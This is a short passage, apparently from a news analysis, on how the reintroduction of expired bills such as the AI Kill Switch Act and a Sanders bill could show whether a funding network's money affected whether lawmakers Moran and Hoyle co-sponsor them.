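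In January, the sponsors of expired bills will have to introduce them again and collect new signatures, which will allow a simple check on whether the money had an effect. If the AI Kill Switch Act and the Sanders bill return, Moran and Hoyle will each have to decide whether to sign on again. One refusal would not prove that the money had worked, but if members the network had supported tended to refuse and their colleagues did not, the difference would be hard to explain any other way.
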